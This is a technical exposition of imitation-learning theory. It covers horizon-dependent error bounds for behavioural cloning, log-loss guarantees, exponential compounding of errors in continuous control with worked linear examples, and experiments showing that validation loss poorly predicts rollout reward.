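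The analysis is harder when the expert chooses actions at random. The quadratic bound still holds with total-variation distance in place of the mistake rate, but the total-variation error in estimating a distribution over $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions shrinks slowly, at order $\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|/N}$. Rajaraman and colleagues did not need to bound this distance. If the clone plays each action as often as the expert did in the same recorded state, it earns as much as the expert, on average over datasets, until it reaches an unrecorded state. Its expected loss is therefore of order $|\mathcal{S}|H^2\log(N)/N$, almost the same as for a deterministic expert.

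### Removing the horizon with log-loss

In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra showed that ordinary behavioural cloning with the negative log-likelihood, or *log-loss*, can avoid the harmful dependence on the horizon under certain conditions. They obtained this result by analysing whole trajectories instead of single steps.

The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities don't depend on the policy, so minimising the log-loss summed over all steps amounts to choosing the policy under which the complete demonstrations are most likely. Standard theory for maximum likelihood then applies, with each demonstration counting as one sample however long it is. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result for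 a finite class $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes the expert's. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D^2\big(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi_E}\big)\;\le\;\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N},$$

where $D$ is the Hellinger distance between the trajectories that the clone produces and those that the expert produces. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta=0.01$, the right-hand side is 0.037, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand.

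For a deterministic expert, the squared distance $D^2$ is an upper limit on the chance that the clone departs from the expert's actions at any point in a run. One factor of $H$ in the quadratic bound came from limiting this chance to $eH$, and the other came from the reward lost in the steps after a departure. Log-loss training limits the chance directly, so the first factor disappears.

The scale of the rewards determines whether the second factor disappears. If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and $R$ and the expert is deterministic, the expected loss is at most of order $R\log|\Pi|/N$. In the example, this bound is 0.037 if the reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R=H$ and the loss can grow in proportion to the horizon. With a stochastic expert, the guarantee weakens to $R\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/N}$, which raises the bound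 in the example from 0.037 to about 0.19. Cao and Xie note that the slower rate in $N$ is unavoidable if the stochastic expert may be suboptimal.

The log-loss bound also depends on the policy class, through $\log|\Pi|$. If the clone uses the same parameters at every time step, as one neural network would, $\log|\Pi|$ need not grow with $H$. If it may use a separate deterministic rule at each step, there are $|\mathcal{A}|^{|\mathcal{S}|H}$ candidate policies, so $\log|\Pi|$ is $|\mathcal{S}|H\log|\mathcal{A}|$. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the bound then becomes $|\mathcal{S}|H^2\log|\mathcal{A}|/N$, which agrees with the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues apart from the factor $\log|\mathcal{A}|$.

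The hardest condition to meet in practice is that the class includes the expert's policy. An expert may act on information that the clone doesn't receive, or remember earlier events while the clone sees only the current state. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the error then depends on the horizon again. In their examples, the best policy in the class has a squared distance of at most $\varepsilon^2$ from the expert, but log-loss training selects one whose squared distance is of order $\varepsilon^2H$, up to a constant maximum. For $\varepsilon^2=0.0001$ and $H=1{,}000$, the squared distance rises from 0.0001 to roughly 0.1, even with unlimited data.

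Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every method that sums a separate loss for each time step can amplify error by a factor of order $H$, so changing the per-step loss does not remove the amplification. An estimator that compares the probabilities of whole trajectories keeps the factor constant, but it requires a search that is impractical for large models. They also show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant factor even for a simple class of policies that apply a softmax to linear functions of known features. Still, the amplification in all these discrete results is at most polynomial in $H$ if the error is measured in the right way and the clone's probabilities cannot be arbitrarily close to zero.

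### Continuous states with a finite set of actions

Many tasks have continuous states but discrete actions. In the cart and pole task, for example, the controller may have only two actions, left and right. The tabular results of Rajaraman and colleagues are uninformative here because $|\mathcal{S}|$ is infinite. Ross and Bagnell's bound still applies because its derivation doesn't depend on the number of states. The log-loss bound, which depends on the number of candidate policies, also applies.

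The learner can also achieve a small mistake rate. Suppose the expert pushes left whenever a single state variable, spread evenly between 0 and 1, is above some threshold, and right otherwise. The learner can place its threshold halfway between the highest recorded state where the expert pushed right and the lowest where it pushed left. With $n$ independent recorded states, the learner errs on about $1/(2n)$ of the expert's states on average. For $n=1{,}000$ that is 0.0005, and the quadratic bound over 100 steps is 5. In higher dimensions the boundary between left and right is a surface, which takes more data to locate, but the same bound applies once the mistake rate is small. The bound holds even if the dynamics are unstable, because it already allows for the worst outcome after a mistake.

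Sorting an expert's continuous actions into bins also produces a finite action set, but the guarantee changes. The rounding error in each action makes the state drift even if the clone always predicts the right bin. Cao and Xie therefore need two further assumptions, that the effects of small action changes die out along the expert's trajectories and that the clone's action probabilities change smoothly with the state. For a stochastic expert whose binned policy belongs to the class, they obtain an expected loss of order

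$$H\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{N}}+H^2\varepsilon_q ,$$

where $\varepsilon_q$ is the average distance between the expert's action and the one that represents its bin. With $H=100$ and $\varepsilon_q=0.004$, the second term is 40 out of a possible 100, ignoring constants. Their lower bound for this part of the loss is of order $H\varepsilon_q$, or 0.4, so the truth for a given task may be far milder. For a deterministic expert whose actions change slowly enough with the state, ordinary binning also removes the factor $H^2$ from their upper bound.

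The smoothness condition is necessary. Cao and Xie construct a stable task with a deterministic expert whose actions vary smoothly, and a learned scheme for grouping actions that has an average error of order $\varepsilon_q$ on the expert's states. The binned policy still loses a constant fraction of the maximum reward, even if the learner knows that policy exactly.

### Where the discrete argument stops

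All of the discrete guarantees depend on the probability that the clone reproduces the expert's action, or on a distance between distributions that plays the same role. If a deterministic expert chooses from a continuous range, the clone generally fails to match its action exactly, so the mistake rate is $e=1$. The bound on the extra cost over 100 steps is then 100, the maximum possible, even if the clone's pushes are always off by only 0.001.

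Log-loss has the same problem. A finite class of policies would have to contain the expert's exact policy. For an infinite class, the usual technique is to choose finitely many policies so that every other policy is close to one of them. No finite set works here, because two deterministic policies that differ even slightly on every state are at the maximum Hellinger distance from each other. The discrete guarantees can still apply if the expert adds enough random noise to its actions.

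The performance difference lemma itself remains valid for continuous actions. What has to change is the way of limiting each term. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the clone's $Q$-function never changes by more than $L$ per unit change in the action, then

$$\text{execution error}\;\le\;L\times\text{on-expert error}.$$

Squared-error training can make the on-expert error small, and the constant $L$ plays the role that $B$ plays in the discrete bound. But $B$ is at most $H$ when each step costs at most 1, whereas $L$ depends on how the clone and the dynamics together respond to a disturbance. Suppose the cost in the simplified pole model is the size of the tilt. For the clone that halves any tilt at each step, a small error in one push adds at most $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=2$ times its own size to the total cost. For the clone that ignores the tilt, the effect of the same error grows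 by 10% at every step, so $L$ grows exponentially with the horizon.

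## Why can cloning errors grow exponentially in continuous control?

In a discrete task, one mistake can at worst ruin the remaining steps. With continuous actions, a clone makes a small error at almost every step, so the outcome depends on whether the system shrinks or amplifies those errors. If it amplifies them by a constant factor at every step, they grow exponentially with the length of the run.

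### The error recursion

In a system with one state variable, $x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t$, an expert who uses $u=kx$ makes each state $a+k$ times the previous one. The state converges to zero if this factor, called the *closed-loop slope*, lies between −1 and 1.

A clone has its own slope $\hat k$ and perhaps a small offset. Start the expert and the clone in the same state. Let $d_t$ be the distance from the expert's state $x_t$ to the clone's state, and let $e_t$ be the value error, which is the difference between their actions at $x_t$. The clone's action at its own state differs from its action at $x_t$ by $\hat k d_t$, so

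$$d_{t+1}=a\,d_t+\hat k\,d_t+e_t=(a+\hat k)\,d_t+e_t .$$

Applying this repeatedly from $d_1=0$ gives

$$d_{H+1}=\sum_{t=1}^{H}(a+\hat k)^{H-t}\,e_t .$$

Each value error enters once, and the clone's closed-loop slope multiplies it at every later step.

In the simplified pole model, where $a=1.1$, a gentle expert might use $u=-0.2x$, which gives a closed-loop slope of 0.9. If a clone's slope is off by 0.2, the closed-loop slope can be 1.1 instead. The table shows what happens to a single deviation of size 1 for several slope errors.

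| Error in the clone's slope | Closed-loop slope | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.12 | 1.02 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 | 13,781 |

Slope errors below 0.1 do little harm here, because the expert's slope is 0.1 away from the point where deviations start to grow. Larger slope errors make every deviation grow without limit, however small the value errors are.

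Errors can grow exponentially even when the system is stable without control. Suppose $a=0.5$, so that any deviation halves at each step when $u=0$, and suppose the expert slows the return to zero with $u=0.4x$. The closed-loop slope is again 0.9. A clone that uses $u=0.6x$ again gets a slope of 1.1, so its own feedback causes the instability.

With several state variables, the slopes become matrices. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, approximate a smooth nonlinear system in this way near the expert's path. If $A_t$ and $B_t$ are the derivatives of the dynamics with respect to state and action, and $\hat K_t$ is the derivative of the clone's policy, the recursion becomes

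$$d_{t+1}\approx(A_t+B_t\hat K_t)\,d_t+B_t\,e_t .$$

If the matrices stay the same over time, deviations grow exponentially when $A+B\hat K$ has an eigenvalue with absolute value greater than 1. One such eigenvalue is enough, even if deviations shrink in all other directions.

Errors can grow at most exponentially if the dynamics and the policies have bounded slopes. *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (Tu, Robey and colleagues, 2021) gives a general upper bound on the summed distance between two trajectories. If the dynamics change by at most $L_f$ and the policies by at most $L_\pi$ per unit change in input, and the product of the two is well above 1, the bound is of order $(L_fL_\pi)^H$ times the summed differences in action. For a product of 3 and a horizon $H$ of 20, the factor is about 3.5 billion. The bound is so loose that it also holds for systems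 in which errors stay small, and distinguishing these from systems in which errors grow quickly requires further information about stability.

### Why demonstrations may not reveal the slope

Suppose the clone's slope is off by $\Delta k$ and its offset by $\Delta b$. Its error at an expert state $x$ is $\Delta k\,x+\Delta b$. If the expert's states have mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean squared error on them is

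$$\varepsilon^2=(\Delta k)^2\sigma^2+(\Delta k\,\bar x+\Delta b)^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad |\Delta k|\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}.$$

*Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026), on controllers for hot ionised gas, contains the same argument for linear policies with many inputs. In that case, $\sigma^2$ becomes the smallest variance of the expert's states in any direction.

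With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and tilts that vary by 0.05 radians, the slope error is at most 0.02, so the clone of the gentle expert is safe. If the tilts vary by only 0.005 radians, the slope error can reach 0.2, enough to turn 0.9 into 1.1.

Longer demonstrations hardly help. At a closed-loop slope of 0.9, a tilt shrinks to 0.5% of its initial size within 50 steps, so later states add little information about the slope. Zhang and colleagues point out that in several dimensions, the demonstrations can leave out the directions in which a clone's errors grow fastest.

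### Incremental stability

Control theorists have a precise term for systems in which small disturbances die out. A system $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)$ is *exponentially incrementally stable* if there are constants $C\ge1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1 such that any two starting states and any two sequences of actions satisfy

$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\|\;\le\;C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1-x'_1\|+\sum_{j=1}^{t}C\rho^{\,t-j}\,\|u_j-u'_j\| .$$

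The first term is the effect of starting in different places, which fades by a factor of $\rho$ per step. The second term is the effect of acting differently, which fades at the same rate from the moment each difference occurs. Incremental stability compares two trajectories with each other, whereas ordinary stability compares one trajectory with a fixed resting point. Cao and Xie trace related ideas in control theory back to 1989.

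In open loop, the definition describes the dynamics alone, with actions fixed in advance. In closed loop, it describes the dynamics together with a policy, and $u$ is a disturbance added to the policy's action. The pole model is unstable in open loop because its slope is 1.1, but it is stable in closed loop under the expert, with $C=1$ and $\rho=0.9$. Many robot arms are stable in open loop by design. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a policy outputs target positions for a gripper and a fast low-level controller tracks each one, so a slightly wrong target has only a temporary effect.

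If the clone keeps the true system incrementally stable, errors cannot compound. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this for any cost that adds up over the steps and whose value at each step changes by at most 1 per unit change in state or action. Change one of the clone's actions by $\delta$. The cost of that step changes by at most $\delta$, and the state $j$ steps later changes by at most $C\rho^{\,j-1}\delta$. If the clone's action changes by at most $L$ per unit of state, each later step costs at most $(1+L)$ times its change in state. All these effects add up to at most

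$$\delta+(1+L)\,\frac{C}{1-\rho}\,\delta\;\le\;\frac{C}{1-\rho}\,(2+L)\,\delta .$$

This is a limit on the slope of the clone's $Q$-function, and the performance difference lemma turns it into

$$\text{execution error}\;\le\;\frac{C}{1-\rho}\,(2+L)\times\text{on-expert error}.$$

With $C=1$, $\rho=0.9$ and $L=0.2$, the factor is 22 for any horizon $H$. The on-expert error is a sum over the steps, so it may still grow in proportion to $H$.

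Some systems fall between this constant factor and exponential growth. Tu and colleagues analyse systems in which the pull towards the expert's path weakens as the deviation shrinks, so small deviations fade slowly. They describe this weakening with a parameter $a\ge1$. If the summed action error $\ell$ is at most 1, the summed distance between the trajectories is at most of order $H^{1-1/a}\,\ell^{1/a}$. For $H=100$ and $\ell=0.01$, this expression equals 0.01 when $a=1$ (exponential stability) and 1 when $a=2$. The number of demonstrations their method needs doesn't depend on the horizon $H$ when $a=1$, but grows as $H^3$ when $a=2$.

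### Why the learner cannot check stability

All these guarantees require stability of the clone together with the true dynamics. The expert's stability does not carry over to the clone. One can rewrite the recursion with the expert's slope in place of the clone's,

$$d_{t+1}=(a+k)\,d_t+\big[\hat\pi(\hat x_t)-\pi_E(\hat x_t)\big],$$

where $\hat x_t$ is the clone's state. The bracket is a disturbance to a stable system, which sounds harmless. But it is the clone's error at the states it reaches itself. If the clone's slope is off by 0.2, the bracket contains $0.2\,d_t$, and the total slope is 1.1 again.

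A learner that knows the dynamics can avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the system stable. Tu and colleagues assume the learner has this knowledge. Simchowitz and colleagues note that restricting the search this way avoids compounding error but may be computationally inefficient.

A learner that doesn't know the dynamics could still test a clone by running it. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) describes a test that disturbs an action by about as much as the policy errs on held-out demonstrations, then measures whether the deviation grows or shrinks over the following steps. The test needs a trained policy and a system to run it on, and a learner that has only recordings has no such system.

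It could also try to estimate the dynamics from the recordings. This works in directions where the recorded states vary enough, but the clone's slope is already accurate there. In the remaining directions, the recordings may fit several systems, each stable under its own expert but unstable under the expert for another.

### The lower bound for stable systems

Simchowitz and colleagues used this ambiguity to prove that exponential growth can occur even in systems that look easy. They constructed families of tasks with the following properties:

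- The dynamics are deterministic, smooth and exponentially incrementally stable in open loop.
- The expert is deterministic and smooth, and the system is also exponentially incrementally stable under its control.
- The constants $C$ and $\rho$ are the same for every task and every horizon.

The learner gets $n$ demonstrations and doesn't know the dynamics. It must return what the paper calls a *simple* policy, whose action depends only on the current state and possibly random noise. The policy's average action changes by at most $L$ per unit change in state and has second derivatives of at most $M$. Any noise must have the same distribution in every state. Standard neural-network clones with a squared-error loss and a smooth activation function fit this description, as do policies with Gaussian noise of fixed size.

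For any whole numbers $k\ge1$ and $s\ge2$, there is a family of such tasks with $k+2$ state variables for which two statements hold. First, some algorithm that returns simple policies achieves

$$\text{on-expert error}\;\le\;C_1\,n^{-s/k}$$

on every task in the family. This is the best possible rate for learning an $s$-times smooth function of $k$ variables from noiseless samples. Second, for every algorithm that returns simple policies, at least one task in the family has

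$$\text{execution error}\;\ge\;C_2\,\min\Big\{1.05^{H}\,n^{-s/k},\;\frac{1}{ML^2}\Big\}.$$

Both errors are averages over possible datasets, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend only on $k$ and $s$. Up to these constants, the best achievable execution error on the worst task is at least $1.05^H$ times the best achievable on-expert error, until it reaches the cap of $1/(ML^2)$.

The factor $1.05^H$ doubles about every 14 steps. It is about 11 at 50 steps, 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200 steps. To offset 14 extra steps, the learner has to halve its on-expert error. With $k=4$ and $s=2$, halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations, and offsetting 100 extra steps takes about 17,000 times as many.

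The cost of each step lies between 0 and 1, so the execution error can never exceed $H$, just as in the discrete case. "Exponential" describes how quickly a tiny error becomes a large one. The result is also consistent with the quadratic bound for discrete tasks, because that bound is uninformative when a clone almost never matches the expert's action exactly.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove a version of the bound that holds with a probability that doesn't shrink as the horizon or the number of demonstrations grows, so the large errors aren't confined to rare cases. Longer demonstrations don't help, even if they are infinitely long. The system also isn't hard to steer, since an action of moderate size can move it from any state to any other in one step.

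### Two systems with identical demonstrations

The core of the proof is a pair of linear systems with two state variables, $x$ and $y$, and two actions, $u$ and $v$. The construction has a parameter $\mu$, which can be anything above 0 and up to 0.5. With $\mu=0.5$, the systems are

$$\text{System 1:}\quad x_{t+1}=1.5x_t+0.75y_t+u_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=-0.75x_t+v_t,$$

$$\text{System 2:}\quad x_{t+1}=-0.875x_t+0.75y_t+u_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=v_t.$$

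Both systems are stable without any control. In System 1, $x$ would grow by half at every step on its own, but a positive $x$ pushes $y$ down, and a negative $y$ then pushes $x$ down. A deviation of 1 in $x$ rises to about 1.7 and then decays to zero.

Each system has its own expert:

$$\text{Expert 1:}\quad u=-1.5x-0.75y,\quad v=0.75x,$$

$$\text{Expert 2:}\quad u=0.875x-0.75y,\quad v=0.$$

Each expert cancels all the terms in its own system, so it moves any state to $(0,0)$ in a single step. Suppose every demonstration starts with $x=0$ and some value of $y$. Both experts choose $u=-0.75y$ and $v=0$, and in both systems the next state is $(0,0)$ and the state stays there. The demonstrations are identical, so the learner cannot determine which system it is in, however much data it has.

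A linear clone that fits these demonstrations exactly must have the form

$$u=\alpha x-0.75y,\qquad v=\beta x,$$

where the data leave $\alpha$ and $\beta$ open. Inserting this into the two systems gives

$$x_{t+1}=(1.5+\alpha)\,x_t\quad\text{in System 1},\qquad x_{t+1}=(\alpha-0.875)\,x_t\quad\text{in System 2}.$$

The two factors always differ by 2.375. Both systems are stable only if both factors lie between −1 and 1, an interval only 2 wide, so at least one system is unstable whatever the learner chooses for $\alpha$.

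| Choice of $\alpha$ | Factor in System 1 | Factor in System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 (copies Expert 1) | 0 | −2.375 |
| 0.875 (copies Expert 2) | 2.375 | 0 |
| 0 (ignores $x$) | 1.5 | −0.875 |
| −0.3125 (best compromise) | 1.1875 | −1.1875 |

Even with the best compromise, a deviation in $x$ grows by a factor of 1.1875 per step, which is about 970-fold in 40 steps. (Simchowitz and colleagues state a slightly weaker factor, $1+\mu/4$, or 1.125 here, which is enough for their proof. The equations above give $1+3\mu/8$.)

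A policy that always outputs zero would keep both systems stable, but it doesn't fit the demonstrations, in which the expert responds to $y$ with $u=-0.75y$. Imitating this response is dangerous because it cancels the effect of $y$ on $x$. In System 1 that effect stabilizes $x$, so an expert that cancels it has to control $x$ directly, as Expert 1 does with the term $-1.5x$. The clone learns to cancel the effect, but the demonstrations don't show how to control $x$ instead.

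The *gap metric*, an older measure from control theory, describes how far two systems can differ and still be stable under the same controller. Here, doing nothing keeps both systems stable. The difficulty arises only because the clone must also match the expert on the recorded states.

### Where the first error comes from

The linear pair is not enough to prove the theorem, because a clone can learn the response to $y$ exactly from noiseless data. Then $x$ stays at zero, and there is no deviation to grow. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore added a nonlinear part that no learner can estimate exactly.

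Half of the demonstrations start in a separate region of the state space. There, the expert's action is $u=g(z)$, where $z$ stands for $k$ further state variables and $g$ is an unknown smooth function. The dynamics subtract the same function, so that in simplified form

$$x_2=u_1-g(z_1).$$

The expert's action cancels $g$ exactly, and the state moves to zero. A clone with an estimate $\hat g$ instead arrives at $x_2=\hat g(z_1)-g(z_1)$. Its regression error is now a deviation in $x$, the one direction in which the clone can't learn how to respond from the demonstrations. From the second step on, the state is in the region where the linear pair applies, and the deviation grows.

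With $k=4$, $s=2$ and 10,000 demonstrations, the first error is about 0.01, ignoring constants. It grows by a factor of 1.1875 per step and reaches 1 after about 27 steps. With a million demonstrations, a hundred times as many, the first error is about 0.001 and reaches 1 after about 40 steps, 13 more than before.

The proof takes $g$ from a class of smooth functions for which an error of typical size occurs with a fixed probability, however many samples the learner has. A linear $g$ would not work, because finitely many noiseless samples would determine it. If the learner made large errors on a few rare inputs and none elsewhere, magnifying them would make little difference, because costs cannot exceed 1 and the large errors would already be close to that limit.

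Real clones are not linear, and each of the conditions on simple policies serves to extend the argument to them:

- Smoothness makes the policy nearly linear close to zero. Demonstrations in a small ball around zero then determine its response to every variable except $x$, up to a small error, and the linear argument applies approximately.
- State-independent noise cannot help. If two runs receive the same random noise, it cancels out of the difference between them, and this difference grows as it would without noise. At least one of the two runs must therefore end up far from zero.
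- A policy without memory cannot observe how $x$ responds to its first few actions and adjust $\alpha$ accordingly.

The argument that nonlinear trajectories also separate exponentially adapts a proof about how optimisation algorithms move away from saddle points, which are flat spots that are neither a minimum nor a maximum. The formal proof sets $\mu=0.25$ and guarantees growth by a factor of $17/16=1.0625$ per step, which the theorem rounds down to 1.05.

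The cap of $1/(ML^2)$ also comes from smoothness. A learner could keep the natural safeguard by departing from the expert's response to $y$, but a smooth policy can't do this without an execution error of at least about $1/(ML^2)$. The cap falls as $L$ and $M$ grow, so the guarantee weakens for policies that change more abruptly.

### Policies with state-dependent randomness

Some policies use noise that varies with the state. Gaussian policies can add more noise in some states than in others, and mixture policies choose at random between several distinct actions. For a broad class of these, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a weaker bound on the same family of tasks. The average action must still be smooth, and the randomness must not consist mainly of very rare, very large jumps. With $\varepsilon_n=n^{-s/k}$ and enough demonstrations, the execution error on the worst task is then at least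 of order

$$\min\big\{1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n,\;\varepsilon_n^{\,1-q}\big\},$$

where $q$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the type of randomness. Execution error here means the root-mean-square cost, which gives more weight to rare large failures than the average does.

The growth is still exponential at first, but it may stop much earlier. If $q$ were 0.1, the bound would guarantee amplification of only 2.5 times for an on-expert error of 0.0001, and four times for an error of 0.000001. The paper also shows that certain random policies keep the error this low on its construction, so the early limit is not just a weakness of the proof.

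### The lower bound for unstable systems

If the dynamics may be unstable in open loop, no choice of policy avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a second family of tasks, again with smooth dynamics and smooth deterministic experts. Some algorithm has an on-expert error of at most $C_1n^{-s/k}$ on all of them, but for every algorithm there is a task with

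$$\text{execution error}\;\ge\;C_2\,\min\big\{2^{H}\,n^{-s/k},\;1\big\}.$$

The policy may be random, change abruptly and depend on everything earlier in the run. Ignoring constants, an initial error of 0.001 becomes a complete failure within ten steps.

The experts in this family are as robust as possible, because they correct any deviation in a single step. As before, the first step contains a function that the clone can't learn exactly. From then on, the dynamics stretch any deviation by a factor $\rho$ and rotate it in a direction that is different at every step:

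$$d_{t+1}=\rho\,O_t\,d_t+u_t .$$

The rotation $O_t$ is part of the dynamics, and the expert's policy cancels it. The demonstrations contain no deviations after the first step, so the learner can't infer the rotations from them. Remembering earlier steps doesn't help, because each rotation is unrelated to the ones before.

The proof draws the rotations at random. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. In 100 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.1. Any action the clone chooses is therefore nearly perpendicular to the rotated deviation, and adding a perpendicular vector cannot make a vector shorter. With high probability, the deviation grows by a factor of at least $\sqrt\rho$ per step, so it at least doubles when $\rho=4$.

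The argument needs enough dimensions for the clone to be unlucky at every step. The theorem requires $H\le\tfrac12e^{d/8}$, where $H$ is the horizon and $d$ is the number of state variables. A horizon of 50 requires at least 37 variables and a horizon of 100 at least 43, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. In one dimension, a rotation can only keep or reverse the sign, and a clone can cope with that if it is allowed to act randomly or use past states.

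Zhang and colleagues conclude from the two results that a different kind of policy may be enough to stop the exponential growth of errors in stable systems. In unstable systems, they conclude, no change to the algorithm can rule out this growth as long as the data come only from the expert's normal operation.

### What the lower bounds cover

These are worst-case results for constructed families of tasks. Every algorithm does badly on some task in each family, but it may do well on the others. For example, a learner that happens to choose $\alpha=-1.5$ imitates perfectly in System 1. The theorems don't establish whether typical robot tasks resemble either family, or how often demonstrations leave a dangerous direction unexplored. The growth rates of 1.05 and 2 come from the constructions and aren't estimates for real machines.

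In their abstract, Simchowitz and colleagues list the exceptions to exponential error growth in stable systems: policies that are not smooth, that have memory or whose randomness depends strongly on the state, and expert data that are sufficiently spread out. Such data can prevent compounding error even when the dynamics are unstable in open loop. Open-loop stability is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for ordinary cloning to succeed.

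The theorems cover more than behavioural cloning, however, because they restrict at most the policy that the learner returns, not how the learner computes it. *Offline reinforcement learning*, for example, computes a policy from a fixed log of states, actions and rewards. In both families, every task has the same cost function, so the learner may know it in full, and the expert's cost is always zero. The recorded rewards therefore contain no information about which system produced them.

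The same holds for inverse reinforcement learning if the learner cannot interact with the environment. Even if it inferred the reward perfectly, it would still need to know the dynamics to plan, and the demonstrations fit both systems equally well. In a stable system, only the weaker bound may apply if the planner returns a soft-optimal policy, because such a policy usually has noise that varies with the state. In an unstable system, the $2^H$ bound applies to any policy.

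Inverse methods often have the advantage of known dynamics or permission to practise, which these theorems exclude. In the linear pair, a single practice step would show the learner which system it is in. If it started from $x=1$ and $y=0$ and took no action, $x$ would move to 1.5 in System 1 and to −0.875 in System 2.

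## Does a low test error predict good behaviour in practice?

Engineers usually know a clone's loss on held-out demonstrations before they run it. This *validation loss* estimates the on-expert error. The lower bounds prove that it can be tiny on some tasks while the execution error is large, but they don't show whether this happens on tasks that people care about. Several groups have measured both quantities for the same policies.

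### A stable system in which training makes the clone worse

Simchowitz and colleagues simulated the stable task from their lower bound, with four state variables and $\mu=0.125$. The unknown function $g$ was a small neural network with random weights. The clones were networks of a similar design, so the learning problem was feasible. Simchowitz and colleagues trained them on 8,192 demonstrations for 10,000 steps with a squared-error loss, then ran them for up to 32 steps from 80 starting states and recorded the largest deviation in $x$, the direction in which the expert stays at zero.

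During a single training run, the validation loss fell while the deviation in execution rose. The learned policies were compared with two policies that ignore the demonstrations. One pushed at random, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 in each direction, and the other did nothing. Both deviated more than the cloned policies at first, but their deviations did not build up over time and ended up smaller than those of every learned policy.

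The linear equations suggest why more training can do harm. With $\mu=0.125$, System 1 is

$$x_{t+1}=1.125x_t+0.1875y_t+u_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=-0.1875x_t+0.75y_t+v_t .$$

The expert responds to $y$ with $u=-0.1875y$. Suppose a clone has learned a fraction $\kappa$ of this response and, unlike a real network, doesn't respond to $x$ at all. At $\kappa=0$ the clone does nothing, and the system is stable. The system becomes unstable once $\kappa$ exceeds $1/9$, when the squared error in this response has fallen by only about a fifth, so most of the improvement in the loss comes after the system has become unstable. At $\kappa=1$ the error in this response is zero, but a deviation in $x$ grows by 12.5% per step, or 34-fold in 30 steps.

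The task is deliberately hard because the clone's first error is always in the one direction that the demonstrations don't cover. Random pushes do well only because the score measures just the deviation in $x$ and the system settles by itself. A policy that does nothing would be useless to a robot that has to pick something up. The simulation shows that validation loss can rank checkpoints in the wrong order, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

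### Reward swings between neighbouring checkpoints

Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, used standard locomotion tasks that were not designed to make cloning fail. Five simulated bodies (Walker2d, Hopper, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid) had to move forward for 1,000 time steps. Most of the experiments use Walker2d, a pair of legs that can fall over.

Block and colleagues made the learning problem as easy as they could. The expert was a deterministic neural network, the clone was a larger one, and they used 900 demonstrations for training and 100 for validation. Even so, the reward could change by more than half of its maximum from one training step to the next, while the cloning loss changed by less than 1% of its range. The simulator is deterministic and every checkpoint started from the same 20 initial states, so chance in the evaluation does not explain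 the swings in reward.

They then took individual checkpoints and shifted the weights by small amounts along two training gradients. The loss changed almost linearly, by about 50 per unit of distance between weights. The reward changed erratically, at a maximum rate of at least 20,000 per unit of distance. Loss and reward have different units, but their shapes clearly differed, with good and bad policies side by side in a region where the loss was smooth.

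The immediate cause was the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each update from a small random batch of examples (32 here) and so keeps the weights jittering. Fresh demonstrations at every training step did not stop the swings, so a shortage of data was not to blame. Changes of architecture and standard regularisation did not help either. Larger batches and a faster decay of the learning rate did, but they slowed training down. The most effective remedy was to keep a running average of the weights $\theta_t$ and to run the policy with the averaged weights $\tilde\theta_t$:

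$$\tilde\theta_{t+1}=(1-\gamma_t)\,\tilde\theta_t+\gamma_t\,\theta_{t+1},$$

where $\gamma_t$ is a small number (not the discount factor).

| Clone on Walker2d | Final loss, with or without averaging | Reward range without averaging | Reward range with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 0.016 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 6 layers | 0.015 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| 4-layer transformer | 0.013 | 0.56 | 0.10 |

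*Range of the mean reward over the middle half of training, as a fraction of the expert's reward. All three networks have a width of 1,024.*

Averaging made the swings five to nine times smaller, but the final loss was the same to three decimal places. Someone looking only at the loss would therefore have seen no reason to use averaging.

The loss was still useful for coarse comparisons. The smallest network finished with a loss of 0.075 and 66% of the expert's reward, while all the others finished at 0.054 or below and earned at least 97%. Most of these larger networks matched the expert by the end even without averaging, because the learning rate had decayed to zero, but picking a checkpoint from the middle of training was risky.

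Block and colleagues suggest that training noise moves the weights back and forth between policies that amplify errors and policies that don't. Suppose the expert's closed-loop slope is exactly 1, so deviations neither grow nor shrink. A clone whose slope is 0.005 too high and one whose slope is 0.005 too low have the same squared error on every expert state. Over 1,000 steps, the first multiplies a deviation by 147 and the second reduces it to less than 1% of its size. In a constructed example of this kind, they prove that clones with slope errors of up to $\delta$ have a loss of at most order $H\delta^2$, but the worst of them loses reward of at least order $H(e^{cH\delta}-1)$ for some constant $c$.

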